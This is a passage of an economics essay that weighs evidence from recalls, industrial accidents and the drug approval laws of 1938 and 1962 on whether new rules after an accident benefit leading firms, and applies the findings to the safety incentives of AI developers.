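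The lobbying results show that large firms often expect a costly rule to benefit them, which gives some support to the premise about foresight. They do not show that the rules later raised profits, or that firms consider future rules when they set their safety budgets.

### Who bears the cost

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how firms use personal data, lets researchers test how a costly rule affects competition when it takes effect. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites through 2018. They visited each one repeatedly through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside companies supplied its advertising, visitor statistics and other services.

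One week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites were using about 15 percent fewer of these suppliers and tended to keep the largest. Market concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares, rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171, on a scale where 10,000 means one firm has the whole market. In advertising, it rose by 25 percent. Sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside another supplier and dropped one of the two kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen slightly.

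By the end of the year, the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to about their earlier levels, so a leading firm would have kept little of the protection it gained from the law. Advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about these later figures because the use of suppliers had been growing before the law and the study had no good comparison group. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law.

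A larger market share also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit. The suppliers' total business shrank, at least at first, and Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices. The law also worked differently from the Cournot example. They suggest that websites may have favoured large suppliers because those suppliers offered better products or less legal risk. After an AI accident, business customers might turn to the best-known developer for the same reasons, unless that developer had caused the accident.

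Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what firms of different sizes spend on compliance. They reviewed descriptions of 19,636 work tasks, identified 829 that involved regulation, and combined these with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory tasks by the narrowest definition and 3.33 percent by the broadest, which includes tax compliance.

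Mid-sized firms spent the largest share of their wage bill on compliance. At firms with around 500 employees, that share was about 47 percent greater than at the smallest firms and 18 percent greater than at the largest. Small firms were exempt from many rules, while large ones could save money by giving the work to specialists. Trebbi and colleagues found no sign that differences in enforcement explained much of the gap.

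This pattern could still favour an AI leader over a mid-sized challenger, but the advantage would be small. On the narrow measure, an 18 percent gap is only a few tenths of a percentage point of the wage bill, which is unlikely to put a firm out of business. A strict licensing law might cost firms much more than the ordinary mix of rules that Trebbi and colleagues studied. Their figures also leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, and they cover only firms already operating, so they miss any start-up that never opened because it couldn't afford a permit.

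Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, found that regulation burdened small firms more than large ones. Regulators' own forecasts put the average cost of major American environmental, workplace and similar rules from 1970 to 2018 at $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones. These forecasts include equipment, while Trebbi and colleagues measured what firms spent on staff, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

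Singla also found that when an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment grew by 1.4 percent at large firms and fell by 1.5 percent at small ones, compared with similar firms in the same state and industry. Profit rates rose by 1.2 percentage points for firms above the 90th percentile and did not change for those below the median. Rules that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that some other trend in the affected industries explains the results.

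Of these studies, Singla's most directly supports the premise that rules can raise a leading firm's profit. But even a doubling of regulatory costs brings only a modest gain, and that gain is an average across many industries and rules. Singla also found, from firms' comments on proposed rules, that large firms opposed regulation in general but pushed for the rules that hurt small firms. A leading firm that didn't know which kind of rule an accident would bring would have less reason to expect a gain.

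## What an accident costs the firm responsible

Even a law that raises the leader's profit has little effect on how careful the leader is if an accident costs it far more than the law adds. The worked example uses an assumed value of $4 billion for the leader's own loss, L. A real firm's loss has several parts, some much harder to measure than others.

Damages and fines are the easiest costs to count, though they may come years later. The firm may also have to pay to find the fault, recall the product, and fix or destroy it. Customers may stop buying the product and the firm's other products too. Regulators may inspect the firm more often, delay its next approvals, or stop its sales, as they did when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes.

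The firm can also lose time. According to *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, a study of American medical-device makers, a single recall delayed a firm's own new products by up to 43 days, which cost it more than $10 million in revenue. A competitor's recall sped up the firm's new products. A 43-day delay could erase much of an AI developer's lead if it is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

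Other losses also fall on firms that had no accident. Customers may distrust a whole class of products, and new rules may raise every firm's costs. The firm responsible bears its share of these losses, so it still has a reason to be careful, but they don't weaken its position relative to its rivals.

### Reading the loss from share prices

Event studies estimate a firm's loss from the change in its share price around an announcement. The researcher predicts how the shares would have moved without the news, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtracts this prediction from the actual change. If a company's shares fall 7 percent in a week when the market falls 1 percent, the "excess return" is about −6 percent. Averaging over many similar announcements helps cancel out the effects of unrelated news. Because share prices reflect expected future profits, the method can pick up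 expected losses from lawsuits and lost customers long before they appear in a company's accounts.

Investors react only to what they did not already expect. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman made this point in a paper on product recalls for the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984). If a recall costs shareholders K, and investors already thought it had probability p, the shares fall by only (1 − p)K when it happens. Each large American carmaker had two or three major recalls a year, so the probability of one in any two-week period was about one in ten. A measured fall of 1.6 percent therefore implied a true cost of about 1.8 percent.

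The fall in the share price also includes the effect investors expect new rules to have on the firm. In the worked example, the leader's market value would fall by only its net loss, L − qG, or about $2 billion, which an observer could easily mistake for the whole of L.

Changes in the leader's value on later dates can help separate the two. Suppose that after the accident, investors give the licensing law a 60 percent chance of passing. If it passes, the leader's value should rise by the remaining 40 percent of its $4 billion gain, or $1.6 billion. If legislators reject it, the value should fall by $2.4 billion. In practice, news about a law emerges over months of hearings and drafts, so researchers can rarely measure its effect this clearly.

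Share prices reflect what investors believe, and investors can be wrong. Managers may also believe something different, or care more about this year's sales than about the share price. And a large loss after an accident does not show how much the firm had spent on preventing the accident.

### Recalls of medicines and cars

Jarrell and Peltzman examined 32 drug recalls by 19 companies from 1974 to 1982. More than half involved defects that could kill or seriously injure people. Over the two weeks around the first public news, the recalling company's shares lost an average of 6.13 percent relative to the market. The direct costs, such as destroying the faulty drugs, came to only 0.53 percent of the company's value.

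Companies lost an average of 3.76 percent of their share value after recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* did not report and 6.36 percent after those it did. In five further cases, the company withdrew the product from the market, and the average loss was 12.18 percent. Jarrell and Peltzman attributed much of the gap between direct costs and share losses to lost goodwill: investors expected customers to avoid the company's other products. They could not fully explain this expectation, since one recall did not seem to predict another.

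A firm's goodwill can recover after an accident. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic) presents a model, fitted to recall and share-price data, in which a defect lowers the firm's price and value, which then climb steadily until the next defect. In the model, reputation accounts for 8.3 percent of a firm's value. A leader that lost customers after an accident would find a licensing law especially useful during this recovery, because newcomers could not take its place.

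One of the drug cases shows how badly investors can misjudge a loss. A.H. Robins stopped selling its contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, in 1974 after reports of deaths. The firm lost about $150 million in market value around the announcements. Jarrell and Peltzman estimated in 1984 that the lawsuits and withdrawal would cost less than a third of that, and suggested that the market's penalty probably exceeded the harm. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, and a court later estimated the victims' claims at nearly $2.5 billion. Anyone who had used the share price to judge whether Robins faced enough of the cost would have been wrong.

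Car recalls were more frequent and each cost less. In 116 major recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981, the recalling company's shares lost an average of 1.6 percent, or about $200 per recalled car in 1981 dollars. General Motors reported spending about $35 per car on its 1982 recalls, so most of the loss again seemed to come from something other than repairs.

Gerard Butters, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who commented on the paper, suspected that the stock market overreacted. He also pointed out that a costly recall encourages care only if careful firms have fewer recalls, which would not be the case if regulators ordered them arbitrarily. He added that the industries studied were already closely regulated, and that investors might have been reacting to fears of tighter rules.

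These results make the third premise hard to satisfy. If an AI leader worth $1 trillion lost 6 percent of its value after an accident, it would lose $60 billion. If the accident also made a law worth $4 billion to the firm 50 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be $2 billion, or about 3 percent of the loss. But the percentages come from companies whose customers could easily buy another brand, and a dominant AI developer might lose fewer customers.

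### What happens to rivals

A rival can pick up the customers who leave the responsible firm, or it can suffer from the same distrust and new rules. Jarrell and Peltzman expected competitors to gain from recalls, but about 50 other drug companies lost an average of 1.17 percent of their stock market value in the two weeks around each recall. Butters estimated that for each dollar of direct recall costs, the recalling company's shareholders lost $12 and the shareholders of other drug companies lost perhaps $25 to $50.

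Fear of new rules explains at least some of these losses. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied recalls in the early 1960s, just before Congress tightened American drug testing. Share prices fell across the industry, although sales of other drugs did not. European companies that did little business in the United States escaped the fall. This pattern is consistent with investors expecting new American rules to raise testing costs, but not with a general loss of trust in medicines.

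Dranove and Olsen found that in drug recalls of the 1970s and 1980s, only the company whose drug was recalled lost value. This conflicts with the 1.17 percent loss for rivals in the earlier study, and the results of other research are also mixed. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* (Cawley and Rizzo, 2005) reviews this work and cites a study of withdrawals from 1966 to 1998 in which competitors' shares rose over the following five days.

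Cawley and Rizzo used American survey data from 1996 to 2002 to study how patients responded to the withdrawal of seven drugs. Some patients also stopped taking the remaining drugs in the same class, but overall those drugs gained users. The results varied by class. A rival can therefore gain customers even while its shares fall, if investors expect stricter rules to cost it more than the extra sales are worth.

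The 1982 Tylenol poisonings help separate the cost of an accident from the cost of the rules that follow it. Someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died. Because the poisoning was a crime, it is little evidence of how careful Johnson & Johnson was. The government quickly required tamper-resistant packaging for medicines sold without a prescription. In *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992), Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain found that Johnson & Johnson lost about 29 percent of its value, or $2.31 billion. Another 28 drug companies together lost $8.68 billion, and their shares fell around the time of the packaging proceedings, not the poisonings.

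That is evidence that investors expected the rules to hurt the industry. But sealing a bottle costs pennies, so the average loss of $310 million per company was probably due partly to other news or an overreaction. The result also doesn't show whether Johnson & Johnson gained from its rivals' higher costs, because rules can raise every company's costs without bringing customers back to the one that had the accident.

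Airlines allow a better test of switching, because some compete on the same routes and others barely compete at all. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) compared the change in each airline's share price with how much its markets overlapped with those of the airline that crashed. If passengers switch, airlines with more overlap should do better. A loss for an airline with no overlap would suggest that people are flying less, or that investors fear new costs for all airlines.

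Bosch and colleagues found both effects in American data from 1978 to 1996. A crash hurt other airlines in general, but those that shared more markets with the crashed airline did better than those that shared fewer. The balance seems to depend on how serious the crash is. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rivals' share prices fell after crashes with many deaths and rose after crashes with few. The crashed airline's own loss also grew with the number of deaths.

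Plane crashes can favour large firms even without new rules. *Mutual forbearance representativeness heuristic and airline safety* examined fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997. When a large airline crashed, its passengers did not move to other large airlines, and small airlines lost passengers. The other large airlines did not start a price war to exploit the crash. If AI customers reacted the same way, an accident at the leading developer could drive them away from unfamiliar start-ups and leave the leader's market share largely intact. The leader's loss would then be smaller than the drug recalls suggest, and a gain from new rules would offset a larger part of it.

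### Mattel and the 2008 toy law

Of these cases, the toy recalls of 2007 come closest to the argument's full sequence, because the company at fault led its market. Between August and October, Mattel, the world's largest toy company, recalled more than two million toys whose paint contained too much lead, which can damage children's brains. Contractors in China had used paint that Mattel had not approved. Mattel also recalled about 18 million toys with small, powerful magnets that children could swallow, a fault in its own designs.

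Many other companies also recalled children's products in 2007. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced 276 recalls of toys and other children's products that year, up from 152 in 2006. One of them, two months before Mattel's first recall over lead, covered 1.5 million *Thomas & Friends* wooden railway toys sold by another company.

In July 2008, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act almost unanimously. American law had long banned the paint on Mattel's toys, but companies did not have to prove that their products complied. The new Act lowered the lead limits and required manufacturers and importers to have children's products tested by an independent laboratory that the Commission recognised. It covered everything made mainly for children aged 12 or under, including clothes and books.

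Safety testing is a fixed cost for each design of toy. The Handmade Toy Alliance, which small makers formed to fight the testing rules, said laboratories were charging as much as $4,000 per design. That adds 4 cents to the cost of each toy if a company makes 100,000 of them, but a woodworker who makes 200 would have to raise the price of each by $20. Selecta, a German maker of wooden toys, stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 because of the cost.

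The Act also let a company use its own laboratory if the Commission found that the laboratory protected children at least as well as an outside one and was shielded from management pressure. Few small makers had a laboratory. In August 2009, the Commission approved several of Mattel's. Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring in independent testing, could now certify its own toys, while a small competitor that had never sold a toy with lead paint had to pay an outside laboratory.

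The advantage over the smallest makers did not last. After their protests, the Commission repeatedly postponed much of the required testing, though independent tests for lead paint began in December 2008. In August 2011, Congress let the Commission excuse companies with up to $1 million in annual sales from many independent tests on products they made no more than 7,500 of a year. These companies still had to meet the safety limits and get independent tests for lead paint and certain other hazards.

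Mattel's costs are easier to find than its gains. The recalls, including those for magnets, cost it about $110 million in 2007. It also paid $12 million to settle with 39 states and a federal penalty of $2.3 million, and it settled a class action by customers. These costs total about $124 million, excluding the class action. Mattel still earned $600 million in 2007, slightly more than the year before. Its profit fell to $380 million in 2008 as the recession began, so the value of the Act alone can't be determined from its accounts.

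A rough calculation suggests the gain was small. Suppose the Act drove out companies that had sold $100 million of toys a year, a fifth of their customers switched to Mattel, and Mattel kept 15 cents of profit on each dollar. Mattel would gain $3 million a year, or $30 million over ten years. If its own recalls raised the chance of the Act by 50 percentage points, the expected gain would be $15 million, about 12 percent of the $124 million. Each of these assumptions is generous. People who buy handmade wooden trains are not the most likely to switch to Mattel, and Congress might well have acted on the other companies' recalls alone. Hasbro, Mattel's largest rival, could afford the tests as easily as Mattel could.

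The Act also made later accidents more expensive by raising the maximum civil penalty for a related series of violations from about $1.8 million to $15 million. Any gain to Mattel has to be weighed against this higher penalty and its own compliance costs.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Mattel expected to profit from a testing law when it decided how closely to supervise its contractors. Congress wrote the exception for company laboratories after the recalls, so if Mattel lobbied for it, that is not evidence of how careful the company was beforehand. Mattel already ran laboratories and had rules about which paint its contractors could use, which suggests poor supervision of a long supply chain more than a decision to save money on safety. The case supports the first premise and part of the second. It shows at most a modest offset on the third and provides no evidence on the fourth.

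### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes let cooling water escape from a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The plant released little radiation, but the cleanup took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985, and the owner, General Public Utilities, stopped paying dividends for several years.

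The losses soon spread to other nuclear energy companies. Cawley and Rizzo cite research showing that these companies' shares fell too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then ordered changes to control rooms, staff training and emergency plans at every plant. Companies building reactors had to redesign them while paying interest on their debt.

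American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. The accident was only part of the reason. Electricity demand had been growing more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and construction costs were already climbing. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before the accident.

The existing operators faced no newcomers for thirty years, but this did not allow them to raise their prices. They were competing with coal and gas, which the new nuclear rules did not affect, and state officials set the prices that most of them could charge. G was still negative, even though the rules kept other nuclear plants out.

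In December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the inspection body whose grades and peer pressure Trout describes. INPO sent experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, and kept the results confidential so that operators would speak openly about their mistakes. The industry's own insurance company, set up the following year, made INPO membership a condition of cover, so an operator that ignored its peers risked losing its insurance.

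Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government's help. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its problems fixed. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left within months.

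### When firms police each other

Shared losses give firms a reason to watch one another, but each would still prefer the others to do the work. Suppose 40 companies each run one plant with a 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, and each accident costs every other company $100 million. Each company then expects to lose $39 million a year from accidents at the other 39 plants. An inspection body that halved the risk at every plant would cut that expected loss by $19.5 million a year.

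Suppose that meeting the inspectors' demands costs each company $10 million a year more than it saves by having fewer accidents of its own. If every company complies, each has a net gain of $9.5 million. But a company that refuses while the others comply saves the extra $10 million and still benefits from their care, so the arrangement needs a way to punish refusal, such as the loss of insurance or a report to the regulator.

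It also requires companies that lose more from a rival's accident than they gain. American electric utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so a utility in Ohio could not win customers from one in Pennsylvania. It shared the bad publicity and the new rules without gaining anything. AI developers sell to many of the same customers, and a leader may gain both the customers a rival loses and the protection of any law that follows. In the worked example, the leader would want to prevent a rival's accident only if it cost the leader more than $2 billion in lost business.

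Leading firms sometimes lose heavily from their rivals' failures. Jarrell and Peltzman found that General Motors, the largest American carmaker, lost an average of 0.97 percent of its value when it recalled its own cars and 1.59 percent when Ford or Chrysler recalled theirs. The estimates are too imprecise to support a strong conclusion about the difference. Jarrell and Peltzman still suggested that such losses might justify more cooperation on design and inspection than economists had assumed.

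Whether the losses spread depends partly on whom customers blame. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examines eight incidents with Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its competitors Airbus and Embraer rose. Airlines as a group showed no clear effect, but those with many Boeing aircraft lost value. Investors seem to have treated the incidents as Boeing's problem, which gave Airbus no financial reason to help solve it.

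The airline results suggest that firms have the strongest reason to cooperate on preventing the worst accidents, because these make customers afraid of every firm. After smaller accidents, competitors may gain customers instead. Members of an association of AI developers might therefore be willing to share methods for preventing a catastrophe, but much less willing to share methods for preventing everyday failures.

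## Medicines: disasters, approval rules and the size of firms

Congress passed the two main American laws on new medicines in 1938 and 1962, each within a year of a drug disaster. Economists later measured how the second law affected large and small drug companies, so medicines are one of the few industries where researchers have traced an accident's effect on competition.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

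In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. As Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The company made 240 gallons. Inspectors recovered all but about six gallons, which killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

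A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the law required neither. The government could seize the stock only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it contained none.

Massengill was a small company, with assets of $300,000 and more than 200 staff in Bristol, according to Time's *Medicine* column. By October 1938, Time's *Medicine* (1938) column reported, victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in damages and the owner had accepted a fine of $16,800. The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records another fine of $9,300. Together these payments came to nearly 60 percent of the company's assets, but the damages were only about $1,500 per death. Even everything the company owned would have come to only about $3,000 per victim.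 A firm that close to being judgment-proof has little financial reason to test its products, whatever it expects from future laws. Massengill survived, and the family kept it until 1971.

According to USP, the body that sets American quality standards for medicines, the reform of the weak 1906 drug law began with a 1933 bill that remained deadlocked until the deaths. Ballentine writes that by 1937 legislators had settled most of their disagreements but had still not acted. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law in June 1938.

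Without the disaster, most of that Act would probably have passed within a few years anyway. But the disaster also led Congress to add a section on new drugs, which required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe before selling it. The added chance of rules, q, was therefore much higher for this section than for the rest of the Act. This section also matters most for competition, because it controls who may enter the market.

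Several tragedies before 1937 led to no new law, although *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it a commonplace among scholars that new regulation follows tragedies. Walter Campbell, then head of the FDA, pointed out that the slimming drug dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people, that the painkiller cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage, and that radium preparations had poisoned others. None of these had advanced the bill. The elixir differed because it killed many people within a few weeks and investigators could trace the deaths to one product.

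### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sleeping pill in the late 1950s, and doctors in dozens of countries later recommended it for morning sickness. It caused severe defects in more than 10,000 babies. Distillers sold it in Britain. In the United States, Richardson-Merrell applied for approval in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe.

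Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how Richardson-Merrell sent more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, and 17 of these women later reported that their babies had deformities.

None of the three companies led the American drug industry. Grünenthal was a family firm founded only in 1946, Distillers was mainly a whisky producer, and Richardson-Merrell was best known for Vicks cold remedies. All three stayed in business. In 1970, Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation, and a German court ended the criminal trial of its managers without a verdict.

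Again, a bill already existed. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 into whether drug companies were fixing prices. According to Higby (2017), in *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, Kefauver's 1961 bill dealt with patents, generic names and advertising, and would have let the FDA judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety. The drug manufacturers' association fought the bill with a large publicity campaign, and the bill never reached a Senate vote. In July 1962, Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive it. President Kennedy signed the revised version, usually called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, that October.

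Because the bill had already failed once, thalidomide probably greatly raised its chance of passing. Congress still cut several provisions, including Kefauver's proposed limits on drug patents. Large companies thus escaped the provisions most likely to expose them to cheaper competitors, while anyone developing a new drug now had to pay for trials to prove that it worked. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, note that many of the problems the cut provisions addressed remain.

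The 1962 law required proof that drugs were effective, which was an odd response to thalidomide, a drug whose problem was safety. The Cato Institute (2024), which generally opposes regulation, quotes two drug researchers who believe that the law would not have kept thalidomide off the American market. But the American victims had received it in unsupervised trials, and the law did address those by requiring companies to give the FDA their animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people.

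An AI developer trying to predict what rules an accident would bring could therefore learn a lot from the bills already before the legislature, possibly more than from the nature of the accident.

### How many drugs the 1962 law cost

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active compound no company had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to Peltzman's figures as reproduced in lecture notes from Stanford University.

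To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model fitted the years before 1962 well. For the years after, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critique of the agency. Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. *Spotlight* (1976), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported the resulting estimate that the law had a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

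This method wrongly counts anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 as an effect of the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) discusses several other possible causes. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. Better science might have led companies to run longer and costlier safety tests anyway. Thalidomide itself might have frightened doctors and manufacturers away from new drugs. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that this fear would have cut the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

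Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the law from these other causes. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Better testing methods or a shortage of easy discoveries should have affected both countries. Fear after thalidomide should have been stronger in Britain, where the drug had been on sale. For each country, Grabowski and colleagues divided the number of new drugs discovered and introduced there by companies' research spending about five years earlier.

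| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By 1966–70, research productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline and that, without the 1962 law, American productivity would have fallen at the same rate. They then estimated that the law multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. That was more than a third of the total increase, so the law had a large effect, but Peltzman was probably wrong to blame the law alone.

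The estimate may be too low, since Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat and British companies also had to meet American requirements to sell there. But the British figures cover only two years before 1962, so the starting point is uncertain. By 1970–74, the total declines were much closer, at eightfold and nearly sevenfold. Britain's stricter law of 1971 could explain why its decline caught up. Or both countries may have been running out of easy discoveries, with American companies running out sooner.

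Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, argued that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant ones. If so, the average new drug's share of sales should have risen. In figures collected by Grabowski and colleagues, it fell from about 0.09 percent of all prescription drug sales for drugs from 1957–61 to about 0.07 percent for those from 1967–71. Peltzman also found, from the judgements of hospitals and other expert groups, that both before and after the law, fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical value because they also reflect advertising and the number of people with a disease, but most independent lists of important new drugs also show a decline.

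### Who could afford the new rules

A rule that doubles the cost of every new drug does not necessarily help the leading companies. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) looked at which companies kept introducing new drugs, and measured each company's share of innovation by its new drugs' sales in the first three years after launch.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
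|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

The four largest companies' early sales of new drugs rose from about $290 million in the first period to about $350 million in the last. Early sales for all other companies combined fell from about $930 million to about $370 million.

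Even so, the four largest companies' share of the whole market did not grow. New drugs had fallen from 20 percent of sales to 5.5 percent. The shortage of new drugs may have been the more valuable protection, since a company with a popular drug now faced fewer new ones that might replace it.

The rules that protected established companies increased what they earned from existing drugs but reduced their return on new ones, which they eventually needed as replacements. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate by David Schwartzman that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972.

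Foreign operations gave large drug companies another advantage. Each of the eight leading innovators had factories in at least eight other countries, so it could sell a drug abroad while waiting for the FDA. Of the 57 American discoveries introduced in Britain in 1960–62, 38 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of the 28 introduced there in 1972–74, 18 reached the United States later or had not reached it. Large AI developers would have less of this advantage, since a small developer can serve foreign customers over the internet without building anything abroad.

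*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) provides the most direct evidence on firm size. It again used British trends as a control, but compared American companies by how much they spent on research. FDA regulation severely reduced the research productivity of the smaller companies. The largest suffered only a moderate decline, and they apparently gained overall because the extra sales from weaker competition more than made up for it.

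This is good evidence for the premise that new rules can raise a leading firm's profit, but it assumes that British trends show what would have happened to American companies of each size without the new rules. If discovery was becoming harder in ways that favoured big American laboratories, for example, Thomas's estimate of the effect of regulation could include some of that advantage. Besides the fixed cost of trials, small companies may have suffered from slower reviews, if the FDA decided faster on applications from companies it already knew.

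### Trust, prevented harm and later entry

Approval can also help newcomers. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, point out that neither doctors nor patients can tell whether a drug is safe and effective by looking at it. Only controlled studies of many patients can establish that, and one expert agency can assess the evidence better than thousands of doctors working separately. Without such an agency, a cautious doctor might prescribe only products from famous companies. FDA approval gives an unknown company's drug some of the credibility that a famous name would provide, and sometimes also helps the maker defend itself in court.

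Danzon and Keuffel report that thousands of small companies entered the industry over about two decades, which is evidence against the permanent entrenchment of large firms. But many of these small companies license their discoveries to large ones that can pay for the final trials. Approval rules may therefore leave room for newcomers in research while established companies still do much of the selling.

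Congress also offset some of the costs it had created. Because trials cost about as much for a drug with few patients as for one with many, companies had little reason to develop treatments for rare diseases. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gave companies that developed them seven years of protection from similar products and a tax credit for half the cost of clinical testing. By 1998, there were more than five times as many of these drugs as in 1979, while the number of other drugs had less than doubled. Some of the increase came from drugs with large markets that companies registered for a rare use. The Act also came 21 years after the law that had made it necessary, which gave established companies a long time to benefit from reduced competition.

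The harm that the rules prevented has to be weighed against the lost drugs. The Becker Friedman Institute explains that Peltzman compared the benefit of keeping ineffective drugs off the market with the value of effective drugs that never arrived. Such a calculation can easily leave out a rare catastrophe that did not happen. Ballentine credits American drug law with sparing the country a thalidomide disaster like those in Germany and Britain. But the credit belongs to the 1938 law, because Kelsey was using its safety requirement, so it does not justify the requirement to prove effectiveness, which Congress added in 1962.

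*Peltzman Revisited* finds that after a 2017 law made generic drugs easier to approve, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. Easier entry also discouraged innovation, but the benefit to consumers was larger. The fast approval of vaccines in 2020 brought far greater gains. These results confirm that approval rules can restrict competition long after Congress adopts them. They are weaker evidence about the 1962 law, since generic manufacturers copy existing drugs instead of discovering new ones.

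### Whether drug companies expected to benefit

Nothing in this history suggests that a leading drug company took less care because it expected new rules to protect it. The companies responsible for the disasters did not gain from them. Massengill was a small manufacturer that would have to pay for safety tests under the new law, and Grünenthal had its main business outside the United States. If Thomas is right, the largest American companies profited from other firms' accidents without paying any of the damages.

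These cases therefore can't show whether a leader's gain would offset much of the loss from its own accident. No evidence suggests that large drug companies withheld safety knowledge from small ones to profit from the smaller firms' disasters.

The available evidence indicates that drug companies did not expect to gain from new rules. They campaigned against Kefauver's bill, and their share prices in the early 1960s suggest that investors feared regulation. The campaign is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original bill also threatened patents and prices, and a large company might have opposed those parts while welcoming the rest. An executive at Eli Lilly later argued that companies would have adopted many of the new safety tests without a law, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. That claim serves the industry's interests, but reputation and lawsuits would have given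 large companies a reason to be careful even if they had expected to gain from new rules.

The advantage was also slow to appear. The four largest companies' share of innovation barely changed in the first five years, partly because companies had begun developing many of that period's drugs under the old rules. A manager deciding in 1961 how thoroughly to test a drug would have had to predict the disaster, the law and an advantage that appeared only in the second half of the decade. An AI developer with a lead of a few months has even less reason to count on a benefit that takes years to arrive.

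## Aviation: airline licences and aircraft certification

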